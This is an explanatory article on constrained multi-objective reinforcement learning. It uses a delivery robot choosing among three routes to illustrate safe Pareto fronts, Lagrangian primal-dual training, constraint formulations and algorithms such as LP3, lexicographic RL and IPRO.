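# Reinforcement learning with several objectives and explicit constraints, including constraints that are only partly observable

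## What does it mean to pursue several objectives under explicit constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, its surroundings change and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Constrained multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward of the textbook version with one for each goal, and adds costs, which are quantities that must stay at or below stated limits.

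Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a legged robot that should move fast and use little energy without falling over. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention cars that must avoid collisions and industrial plants that must keep their temperature within a prescribed range. In each example, the goals can be traded against each other, but only within the limits. The robot can give up some speed to save energy, and people may disagree about whether that is worthwhile, but extra speed cannot justify falling more often than the limit allows.

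### The formal problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy, usually written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in every state, so the agent's choices can be random or fixed. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single delivery.

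The sum of a reward over an episode is the return, and the expected return is its average over all the chance involved, both in the surroundings and in the policy. With $N$ objectives, a vector of $N$ rewards arrives at every step, and each objective has its own expected return:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r_i$ is the reward for objective $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kim and colleagues discount rewards over an infinite number of steps, while Li and colleagues use a fixed number of steps and no discount. The choice makes little difference to this section.

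Costs have the same shape but their own signals. If $c_k$ is the cost for constraint $k$, then $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its expected total, which the formula above gives once $c_k$ replaces $r_i$. Each cost has a limit $d_k$ (papers also say threshold or budget). The whole problem, nearly as Kim and colleagues write it, is

$$\text{maximise } J_1(\pi), \dots, J_N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, M.$$

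A policy is called safe if it meets all $M$ constraints, so a safe policy can still cause harm that nobody specified as a cost. A strictly safe policy stays below every limit by some margin. The Slater condition is the assumption that at least one such policy exists, and many of the guarantees in this field depend on it. Li and colleagues argue that a strictly safe policy is often available in practice, and give the example of a cautious rule-based driving controller that prioritizes collision avoidance and keeps to strict speed limits.

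A single policy rarely maximises every objective, so policies are usually compared by dominance. A policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ if $J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi)$ for every objective $i$ and $J_i(\pi') > J_i(\pi)$ for at least one. Li and colleagues compare only safe policies this way. A safe policy that no other safe policy dominates is safe Pareto optimal, and the outcomes of all such policies make up the safe Pareto front.

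Two of the papers misstate this definition, though both clearly intend the standard one. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) reverses the inequality signs for rewards that the agent is meant to maximise. Kim and colleagues omit the requirement that a dominating policy be strictly better on at least one objective, and without it every policy dominates itself and the front is empty.

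The front narrows the choice of policies but doesn't determine a single one. To choose one, the user specifies a preference, which is a vector of weights for the importance of each objective, and a scalarisation, which is a rule for combining the objective values into one number. The simplest scalarisation is a weighted sum, which Gu and colleagues describe as the most popular formulation in practice. In their version, the weights apply only to the objectives, and the limits on the costs stay the same whatever the weights are.

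### Three routes for a delivery robot

For example, a robot might make the same delivery many times, with three routes to choose from. It has two objectives, speed and energy saving, both scored so that higher is better. Its constraint is a limit of 3 close passes to pedestrians. We assume for now that every number is fixed and known.

| Route | Speed | Energy saving | Cost | Within the limit of 3? |
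|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 6 | No |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | Yes |

Finding the ordinary Pareto front with an existing multi-objective method and then deleting unsafe policies can lose a policy that was dominated only by an unsafe one. Without the limit, A dominates B because it scores higher on both speed (9 against 6) and energy saving (7 against 6). C survives because its energy saving of 8 beats A's 7. The unconstrained front is therefore A and C. Removing A for breaking the limit leaves only C, a slow robot that moves at speed 2.

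Yet B was allowed, with a cost of 2, and it is three times as fast as C. The comparison discarded B because A scored better, even though A is a route the robot is not allowed to take every time. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can be Pareto optimal among the safe ones even though some unsafe policy dominates it. An unconstrained comparison ignores cost, so it discards a safe policy whenever an unsafe one dominates it, and deleting the unsafe policy afterwards does not bring the safe one back. Any safe policy that survives this shortcut is Pareto optimal among the safe policies, because no policy dominates it, but the shortcut can miss others that are too.

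So far the robot has taken the same route every time. A policy may also choose at random, and the limit applies to the expected cost, so route A becomes usable on some deliveries. Suppose the robot takes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The expected cost is $6p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 4p$, which reaches the limit of 3 at $p = 1/4$. The outcome is then

- speed: $0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 6 = 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75$
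- energy saving: $0.25 \times 7 + 0.75 \times 6 = 1.75 + 4.5 = 6.25$

If it mixes A with C instead, the expected cost is $6p$, which reaches 3 at $p = 1/2$:

- speed: $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.5$
- energy saving: $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 8 = 7.5$

These points and C are the corners of the safe Pareto front: (6.75, 6.25), (5.5, 7.5) and (2, 8). The front is the two straight lines that join them in that order. B on its own, at (6, 6), is no longer on the front, because the mixture of A and B at (6.75, 6.25) is better on both objectives and still within the limit. The preference between objectives determines which point on the front is best. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on energy saving, the three corners score 6.6, 6.1 and 3.8, so the robot should mix A with B.

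With random choice, the shortcut still fails, though less badly. Without the limit, the front is now the straight line from A to C, which contains all mixtures of the two. Deleting the mixtures that cost more than 3 leaves the stretch from (5.5, 7.5) to (2, 8), so the best remaining speed is 5.5, while the true safe front reaches 6.75. The shortcut misses every point on the safe front after (5.5, 7.5), up to and including (6.75, 6.25). The policies at these points send the robot down B some of the time, and without the limit they would improve by taking A instead.

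Why do the corners fall exactly there? The tool that explains it is the occupancy measure, which records how often, in expectation, a policy visits each pair of state and action. Once the occupancy measure is known, an expected return is just a weighted sum: the frequency of each pair times its reward, added up over all pairs. Expected costs work the same way. With a single decision to make, the robot's occupancy measure is simply its three probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, and

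$$\text{speed} = 9p_A + 6p_B + 2p_C, \quad \text{energy saving} = 7p_A + 6p_B + 8p_C, \quad \text{cost} = 6p_A + 2p_B \le 3.$$

On a plot of speed against energy saving, the outcomes of all possible mixtures fill a triangle with corners A, B and C. The limit cuts off the corner at A along a straight line. This line crosses side AB at (6.75, 6.25) and side AC at (5.5, 7.5), creating two new corners whose outcomes no single route gives.

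The same holds for problems with many states and steps. Li and colleagues prove that the safe outcomes form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, provided the problem has finitely many states and actions and at least one strictly safe policy. The result depends on allowing policies to choose at random. If the robot had to always take the same route, the safe outcomes would be two isolated points, B and C, both on the front.

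### What the limit applies to

The mixture of A and B meets its constraint with an expected cost of exactly 3. On three deliveries out of four the robot passes close to two pedestrians, and on the fourth it passes close to six, twice the limit. The formal problem allows this because the constraint applies to the average. Whether limiting the average is appropriate depends on what the cost represents. It seems fine for wear on the wheels, but most people would want a stricter constraint on collisions.

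*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to formulate a constraint. Much of the difference between them is whether the limit applies to the expected total cost, the cost of every episode, or the cost at each step.

A limit on expected total cost is among the most popular constraints, partly because such a cost has the same mathematical structure as a return, which makes the two easy to combine. One way to combine them is with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that the algorithm adjusts during training.

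A limit on every episode requires the total cost to stay within bounds with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers this version and notes that the constraint involves no expectation. For the delivery robot, it rules out route A completely, since every delivery by A has a cost of 6. Only B, C and mixtures of the two remain, so the front shrinks to the line from (6, 6) to (2, 8). The best speed drops from 6.75 to 6, and the energy saving at a speed of 5.5 falls from 7.5 to 6.25. Wachi and colleagues expect that constraints that must hold with probability 1 will usually increase safety and lower reward.

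A limit on each step applies to one moment at a time, like a speed limit. Either it or a limit on the total can be the stricter one, depending on the route. Suppose that route A's six close passes come one per street, while both of B's happen at a single crossing. A limit of 1 per step would then admit A and exclude B, whereas the limit on the total does the opposite. A per-step limit, too, can apply to the average cost or have to hold with certainty, and papers use the word "stepwise" in different senses. Li and colleagues limit the *expected* cost at a given step. Other work in the survey requires the cost to stay under the limit at every step with probability 1, in some cases even during learning.

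A limit on the total cost of an episode is equivalent to a limit on the cost of each step, equal to the episode limit minus the accrued cost, which is the cost already incurred in the current episode. If the episode limit is 3 and the accrued cost is 2, the next step may cost at most 1. Wachi and colleagues prove this equivalence for costs that are never negative. The right action may therefore depend on the accrued cost as well as on the state, so the agent has to keep track of both.

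Some constraints forbid certain states. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) works with these, and gives walls and strict physical limitations as examples. A trajectory, the record of states and actions in one episode, is valid only if it includes no forbidden state. The paper calls such constraints "hard", but Gu and colleagues use the same word for ordinary limits on expected total cost, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the term.

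A softer variant limits the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. A limit on expected cost can approximate this if each step in a forbidden state has a cost of 1, because the probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of steps spent there. The approximation is stricter than the original constraint, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone on one delivery in twenty and spends ten steps there each time. Its probability of entering is 0.05, but its expected number of forbidden steps is 0.5, so with a limit of 0.1 it satisfies the constraint on probability and violates the one on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cost function can make a limit on expected cost imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

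Most of the algorithms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues work with expected total cost, and "constraint" without further qualification usually means that.

### When the agent cannot see the whole constraint

So far the agent has known its state, but often it doesn't. A robot with a noisy camera, for example, receives observations that give it only partial information about the state. The best it can do is use its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, to compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. It updates the belief with each new observation, using the rules of probability. The expected cost of an action is then its average cost over the belief. Suppose driving past a parked van has a cost of 5 if someone is standing behind it and 0 otherwise. If the robot's belief gives a probability of 0.2 that someone is there, the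 expected cost of driving past is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. A decision problem of this sort with limits on cost is called a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (constrained POMDP).

"Partly observable constraint" is a looser phrase, and it covers at least three different troubles.

In one case, the state that determines the cost is hidden. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. The cost is a function of the true state and the action, and in their model the agent receives it at every step. But the agent doesn't observe the state, so it must choose an action before it can tell what the action will cost. For example, the number of close passes on the delivery robot's route might depend on how crowded a courtyard is, when the courtyard is around a corner where the robot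 can't see it.

The cost signal can also be absent, late, sparse or wrong. The agent may then observe its state fully and still not know what cost it has incurred. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and an expert marks at most the first unsafe step in each. The learner has to work out how much the other steps contributed. The delivery robot would be in this position if it had no proximity sensor and learned of its close passes from a weekly list of complaints. Even if it knew the exact state of the courtyard, it would still need a cost model, which is a learned predictor of the cost that nobody measures directly.

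In the last case, the rule itself is unknown. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) assumes a well-defined reward but an unspecified cost function, because designing or evaluating one takes a lot of work. The algorithm infers the cost function from an evaluator's feedback on the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* also tries to recover an unknown rule, in this case a set of forbidden states, from data. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers aims and restrictions from observed behaviour. The limit can also be unknown. For example, the robot's operator may know how to count close passes but not whether the acceptable number is 3 or 1.

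There is no sharp line between a faulty signal and an unknown rule. An expert who marks the first unsafe step in a recording is reporting a cost, but if nobody wrote down what "unsafe" means, the marks are also its only definition. A hidden state is easier to distinguish from these two, because more observation, or a better memory of past observations, can reduce the uncertainty about the cost. With an unknown rule, a robot that looks around the corner still can't learn how close a pass must be to count as unsafe.

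## Why not turn the constraints into penalties or extra objectives?

Suppose the delivery robot can observe everything that matters and count its close passes. Instead of setting a limit on close passes, its designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each one and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Safety would then be one more objective with its own weight, as speed and energy saving have. The opposing view is that safety should remain a separate limit, which no gain in speed can justify exceeding.

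A weight sometimes describes the problem better than a limit does. If the robot wears down its wheels and the operator pays for new ones, for example, each unit of wear has a price. A weight also rewards the robot for cutting its close passes from 3 to 1, while a limit of 3 gives it no reason to do so.

People often know what limit they would set on a quantity such as energy use, but not how much weight to give it against the reward. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, motivated by robots whose controls flip between extremes at high frequency. This behaviour can maximise reward in simulation, but it wastes energy and wears out a real machine. The usual remedy is to penalise large control signals. But the best policy depends on the ratio of reward to penalty, and finding the ratio that produces the desired behaviour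 can require a new search for each task. Bohez and colleagues argue that it is easier to state a minimum speed or a maximum energy use for a walking robot.

### A fixed price for each close pass

If the robot's user weights speed at 0.6 and energy saving at 0.4, routes A, B and C score 8.2, 6 and 4.4. Their costs are still 6, 2 and 0. The best safe policy is again to take A a quarter of the time and B the rest of the time, which now scores 6.55.

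If a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per close pass replaces the limit, route A is worth $8.2 - 6\lambda$, B is worth $6 - 2\lambda$, and C stays at 4.4. A and B tie when $2.2 = 4\lambda$, or $\lambda = 0.55$. Below that value, the robot always takes A and breaks the limit. Just above it, the robot always takes B, which meets the limit but leaves a third of the allowance unused and earns only 6 before the penalty. At exactly 0.55, every mixture of A and B is worth 4.9, so the robot has no reason to choose the best mixture within the limit over taking A every time.

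A designer might settle for B, but even that requires a penalty in the right range, and the range changes with the preference weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 8.4, and the critical penalty, above which the robot prefers B to A, rises to 0.60. A penalty of 0.58 kept the robot on B under the old preference but sends it down A under the new one. The robot now makes twice as many close passes as the limit allows, even though nobody changed the safety setting. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) make the strong claim in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning penalty weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a weight to the constraint value of the policy it produces.

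Fixed penalties do sometimes work. If the limit were 2, the best safe policy would be B alone, and any price between 0.55 and 0.8 would select it. (Above 0.8 the robot retreats to C.)

### Letting training set the price

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. Write $J(\pi)$ for the weighted score of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost and $d$ for the limit. The Lagrangian is

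$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and its own term. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on $L$. This is an ordinary problem with one reward, the score minus $\lambda$ times the cost, so any standard algorithm will do.
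2. Hold the policy fixed, measure its cost, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises after the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and falls when the policy stays below it. These methods are called primal-dual because, in optimisation terms, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable.

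For a safe policy, the bracket in $L$ is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the policy's score. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $L$ that any policy reaches with multiplier $\lambda$. Then $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best safe score for every $\lambda \ge 0$. For the robot, $D(0) = 8.2$ and $D(0.8) = 6.8$. The lowest value is $D(0.55) = 6.55$, which equals the score of the best safe mixture. Strong duality holds when the lowest upper bound equals the best safe score, as it does here. Otherwise, the difference between them is the duality gap.

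Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds, even though reinforcement learning problems are not convex in the policy. They consider how the best achievable score changes with the limit. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs, so its score and cost are also the averages of theirs. The best score is therefore a concave function of the limit. For the robot, it rises from 4.4 at a limit of 0 to 6 at a limit of 2, a slope of 0.8, and then to 8.2 at a limit of 6, a slope of 0.55. The right multiplier is the slope at the actual limit, which is 0.55, so allowing one more close pass per delivery would raise the best score by 0.55 points.

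The Slater condition gives an upper bound on the best multiplier $\lambda$. Route C stays 3 below the limit, so its Lagrangian is $4.4 + 3\lambda$, and $D(\lambda)$ is at least that large. At the best multiplier, $D$ equals 6.55, so $\lambda$ is at most $2.15 / 3 \approx 0.72$. If no policy stays strictly below the limit, this bound doesn't hold, and in some problems no finite multiplier is large enough.

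The theorem covers all possible policies, but practical agents use neural networks, which can only approximate them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ in each state, the occupancy measure is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The error vanishes as the network improves, but the bound is loose. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it equals 1, while the largest possible difference is 2. The theorem also requires a single fixed model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. This example has a duality gap that closes only when the range shrinks to a point.

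### The robot in training

Start the robot's multiplier at zero with a step size of 0.04, and assume it finds the best route at each price. Route A overshoots the limit by 3, so each delivery by A raises the price by 0.12. Route B falls short by 1 and lowers it by 0.04. The robot takes A five times in a row, the price climbs to 0.60, two deliveries by B bring it down to 0.52, and from then on this cycle repeats:

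| Multiplier | A after penalty | B after penalty | Route | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 5.08 | 4.96 | A | 6 | 0.64 |
| 0.64 | 4.36 | 4.72 | B | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 4.60 | 4.80 | B | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 4.84 | 4.88 | B | 2 | 0.52 |

One A for every three Bs is the best safe mixture. Over a cycle the average cost is 3 and the average score 6.55. The five early trips down A do put the running average above the limit, but the excess doesn't build up. The multiplier is always 0.04 times the total overrun so far, so once the cycle starts the total stays between 13 and 16 close passes. After a thousand deliveries that is at most 0.016 per delivery. (Avoiding the early overruns as well takes other methods.)

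Yet no row of the table is both safe and optimal. If training stops on the first row, the robot keeps A and breaks the limit on every delivery. If it stops on any other row, the robot keeps B and scores 6.

Learned policies add a difficulty that the robot's simple arithmetic doesn't show. Bohez and colleagues treat task success as the constraint and minimise control effort. An untrained agent fails at the task, so the multiplier rises, and it can grow very large before the agent improves. The scale of the learning signal then varies widely, which destabilises many algorithms. To prevent this, they divide the whole Lagrangian by $1 + \lambda$, so that the multiplier shifts the balance between task success and control effort without inflating the total. They also train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. This suits a walking robot that should hold a minimum speed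 throughout, since a single multiplier only enforces the constraint on average. CoMOGA, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, and CR-MOPO, from Gu and colleagues, avoid unstable multipliers by handling the constraints within the policy update instead.

### Which policy to keep

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the robot's problem is not limited to small examples. The paper's agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss is optimal, and the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

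No fixed weights lead the agent to the good policy. We can set the reward for a step at base to 1 and the reward for a step in each region to that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions together. If either weight exceeds 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the weighted reward doesn't distinguish the good policy from the others.

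The same four researchers wrote this paper and the earlier one on the duality gap, which this one qualifies. In 2019 they presented zero duality gap as grounds for expecting primal-dual training to converge to the optimal solution. In 2021 they pointed out that the best multiplier gives the optimal value, but the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at that multiplier may include many that are unsafe or suboptimal. They expect this to be common. With the multiplier fixed, the Lagrangian acts as a single reward, so some policy that never randomises maximises it. Constrained problems often need a policy that does randomise, and in those cases both kinds of policy maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier.

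The agent's behaviour over time does converge. If the agent keeps updating the multiplier and always acts on the current one, its long-run average costs meet the limits with probability 1, and its average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a single measurement can be from the limit. For the robot, $B = 3$, so the score is guaranteed to be at least $6.55 - 0.18 = 6.37$. The theorem assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, rewards are bounded and cost measurements are unbiased.

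Their algorithm builds on this by adding the multiplier to the state, so that during training the agent learns the best response to many different multipliers. The delivery robot would learn to take A when the multiplier is below 0.55, B when it is between 0.55 and 0.8, and C when it is higher. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the multiplier keeps changing with the measured costs, recording how far the agent has overrun its limits. The robot therefore keeps alternating between A and B.

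Ordinary primal-dual training could also run forever, but it has to relearn the policy every time the multiplier crosses a critical value. In the monitoring problem, the primal-dual agent changed its behaviour about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed that value, and the violations grew in the meantime. The state-augmented agent changed its behaviour in the same rollout. In a larger test with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. This test had no reward to maximise beyond the requirements, so it is evidence that the method satisfies constraints, but not that it balances them well against an objective.

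One could instead store all the policies from training and pick one at random for each delivery. This is easy for the robot, which has only two policies to store. It is much harder with large neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not give the average of their behaviour.

Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, faced this question in warehouse simulations. Their agent decides which storage containers go to human stations and which to robots, under four constraints on queues and stock. They warn that a mixture of policies can look safe because errors cancel, as when one policy veers into danger on the left and another on the right. In their simulations a single policy did satisfy all the constraints, although the theory doesn't guarantee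 this. They also prove that, after reformulating the problem, one can extract a single policy whose Lagrangian value is close to that of the best mixture. With the plain Lagrangian, a close value would not be enough to ensure that the policy meets the constraints. For example, with a multiplier of 0.55, A and B on their own both have a Lagrangian value of exactly 6.55, but A is at twice the limit.

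### Learning the preference that meets the limit

Since the multiplier is a weight on cost, constrained learning can also be seen as a search for the right preference among objectives. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea with Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), which treats the task reward and each cost as separate objectives. LP3 trains a policy for the current preference while adjusting the preference until the policy meets the limits. It combines the two views of safety, since the agent optimises a weighted combination of the objectives but the limits determine the weights.

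LP3 leaves open how to adjust the preference and how to train the policy for it. If we combine the objectives in a weighted sum and raise the weight on cost after a violation, we get the Lagrangian method. For the delivery robot, a multiplier of 0.55 is equivalent to weights of $1/1.55 \approx 0.645$ on the score and 0.355 on avoiding cost.

A weighted sum of objectives depends on their units. Measuring energy in joules instead of kilojoules, for example, makes a weight of 0.4 on energy count 1,000 times as much. Huang and colleagues mainly use an optimiser called MO-MPO. Gu and colleagues explain that its preferences set how far each objective may move the policy in one update. Rescaling a reward therefore doesn't change its influence on the policy.

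The experiments favour this version over the weighted sum. On the companion page *solution quality*, Huang and colleagues report that it did better than existing approaches on 7 of 9 continuous control tasks from three suites. The main baseline was their own weighted-sum variant of LP3. The advantage depends on how tight the limit is. For example, one task rewards a simulated humanoid for walking and limits the size of its control signals. At an easy limit of 2 per step (2,000 per episode), the two methods found similarly good policies.

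In another task, a robot pushes a green block into a far corner, and cost accumulates whenever the gripper or the green block comes close to a yellow block. According to the page *sample efficiency*, the MO-MPO version improved task performance and reduced cost faster than the Lagrangian baseline over five random seeds, and it learned consistently across seeds. The policies still differed visibly after 100 million training steps. Five seeds are few, and the comparison comes from the method's designers, but the task is close to the delivery robot's problem.

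LP3 can also learn a distribution over preferences instead of a single one. This helps a user who has no exact limit in mind and wants to see good policies across a range of costs. The page *Set of Policies* shows this for a running humanoid whose control cost must stay below 3 per step. One training run produces a set of policies within that limit, and the user chooses from them afterwards.

### An opponent who picks the constraint

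*Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) replaces the continuous multiplier with a game. It first rewrites the objective and the constraints as constraints of the same form. For the robot, "cost at most 3" becomes "3 minus cost is at least 0", and the objective becomes "score minus $\delta$ is at least 0" for some target $\delta$. The agent chooses a policy, an opponent picks the constraint on which that policy has the smallest margin, and that margin is the agent's payoff. If the agent can guarantee a payoff of at least 0, its policy satisfies every constraint.

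The method finds the best score by bisection on the target $\delta$. With $\delta = 6$ the robot can guarantee about 0.35, so the target is too low. With $\delta = 7$ the best guarantee is about $-0.29$, so no safe policy reaches it. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to $\delta = 6.55$, where the guarantee is 0 and the robot's best policy takes A a quarter of the time. The constraint weights are still implicit in this method, since an opponent who randomised would put weights of 0.645 and 0.355 on the two constraints, the same as in LP3.

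The opponent's options are finite, so the algorithm can be a form of Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each state and action. This version stores one for each combination of state, action and constraint. In a test with three actions and three requirements, the only solution was to take each action a third of the time. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the learned probabilities settled at one third each after about 1,000 steps.

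That test has a single state, and the convergence claim calls for some caution when there are more. The learned policy maximises the worst margin from the current state onwards and ignores margins already accrued. Suppose the first step gives margins of $+1$ and $-1$ on two constraints, and the second step offers a choice between $(-1, +2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The first option satisfies both constraints over the two steps. But the agent compares future worst margins of $-1$ and $0$, picks the second option and violates the second constraint.

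### Ranking objectives instead of weighing them

A designer can also rank safety first instead of giving it a penalty weight. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) develop algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The agent maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. They prove convergence for both value-based and policy-gradient versions, and find that learning time grows more slowly than the number of rewards.

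If the ranking is applied strictly with safety first, the delivery robot must take C, because zero close passes beats two regardless of speed. Thresholded lexicographic ordering relaxes this by counting any policy that meets the limit as safe enough and using the next objective to choose among those policies. If the robot may randomise and compares whole policies, this is equivalent to the constrained problem and gives the same answer, 6.55.

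An agent that applies the rule to one action at a time normally picks a single action, so it can't find the mixture and is left with B. It can also fail to count the cost it has already accrued. Suppose a robot has made two close passes and can finish by a fast street with two more or a slow street with none. The cost still to come is at most 2, so both streets meet a threshold of 3. The robot takes the fast one and finishes with four close passes.

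A different problem arises if no policy can meet the limit. The agent then compares policies on safety alone, so it will give up any amount of speed to exceed the limit by slightly less.

In practice, an agent that fails to learn the first objective can end up optimising a lower-ranked one instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compares its method with algorithms for constrained learning. In one environment, the method learned quite safe policies, and its value-based version earned the most reward among the safer ones. In another, the first objective was too hard to learn, so the agents optimised the second, and the lexicographic actor-critic earned roughly as much reward as agents trained without constraints. The paper describes this as failing gracefully. For a designer who ranked safety first because it matters most, this is worse than failing with a low reward,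 because a high reward hides the problem.

### Using limits to trace the front

Some algorithms do the reverse and add constraints to problems that had none, because weighted sums can miss points on the Pareto front when policies can't randomise. Suppose three policies have outcomes (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another, but no weights select the middle one. At equal weights it scores 4 and the others score 5, and changing the weights only raises the score of one of the extremes. Requiring at least 3 on the first objective and maximising the second selects (4, 4).

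Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, turn this into an algorithm called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). They focus mainly on policies that never randomise, which users may prefer for safety or accountability. IPRO starts with a box that must contain the whole front. It picks a point in the box and uses a solver to look for a policy that beats that point on every objective. If the solver finds one, IPRO discards the outcomes that the new policy dominates. It also discards those that would beat the new policy on every objective, since the solver would otherwise have found something better. If the solver fails, IPRO discards every outcome strictly better than the chosen point.

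At each stage this gives an upper bound on the distance from the policies found so far to any that are missing. However, it can take many solver calls, and each call solves a full learning problem. If each objective spans ten steps of the chosen tolerance, the worst case is $10^2 - 9^2 = 19$ calls for two objectives and $10^3 - 9^3 = 271$ for three.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed C-MORL, the algorithm in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, to handle more objectives. It first trains a few policies in parallel with fixed preferences. It then finds sparse parts of the Pareto front and extends the front from there by improving one objective while keeping the others above thresholds close to their current values. On benchmarks with up to nine objectives, C-MORL achieved up to 35% more hypervolume (the volume of outcomes that the front dominates)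 than the best earlier methods, and up to 9% higher expected score for a user with a random preference. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models, maximising one objective with thresholds on the rest.

These algorithms set their own limits to guide the search, and move them when that helps to fill a gap. A safety limit, such as 3 close passes, must stay fixed, so neither method makes a policy safe unless someone also adds the real constraints.

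### Can one reward always express a constraint?

A single fixed reward cannot always encode a limit on expected cost, though the case for penalties often assumes that a clever enough reward can encode any requirement. The delivery robot shows why, and the argument applies to every reward, not just weighted sums. Whatever rewards the three routes are given, a policy that mixes them earns the average of those rewards, weighted by how often it takes each route. So if taking A a quarter of the time is optimal, always taking A is optimal too. One reward can make the best safe policy tie with an unsafe one, but it can't make the safe policy the only optimal one. The state-augmented method avoids this problem by changing the reward as the multiplier changes, and the rule that updates the multiplier is not part of any fixed reward.

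A single reward can, however, express a limit on the cost of every individual episode. The state includes the cost accrued so far, and the agent receives a reward of minus infinity once the total exceeds the limit, so any policy with a positive chance of exceeding it has an expected return of minus infinity. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this construction to Sootla and colleagues. The 2026 paper tracks the constraint in a similar way but keeps the reward bounded, which lets it bound the total violation over time but does not rule violations out.

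Both the extra state and the penalty can matter in practice. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tested them separately. In a grid world, the agent needed both to perform well while staying within its limit. In a highway simulation, an agent that tracked its accrued cost and avoided actions that would exceed the limit was safe without the penalty but overly cautious. Adding a penalty that changed with the situation corrected this.

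## How do algorithms improve several objectives at once without breaking the limits?

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on a cost during training, but it still adds the objectives together into one weighted score. The delivery robot can score all three of its routes and take the best, whereas a neural network can't compare all its possible policies and instead learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A change that raises the weighted score may make one of the objectives worse.

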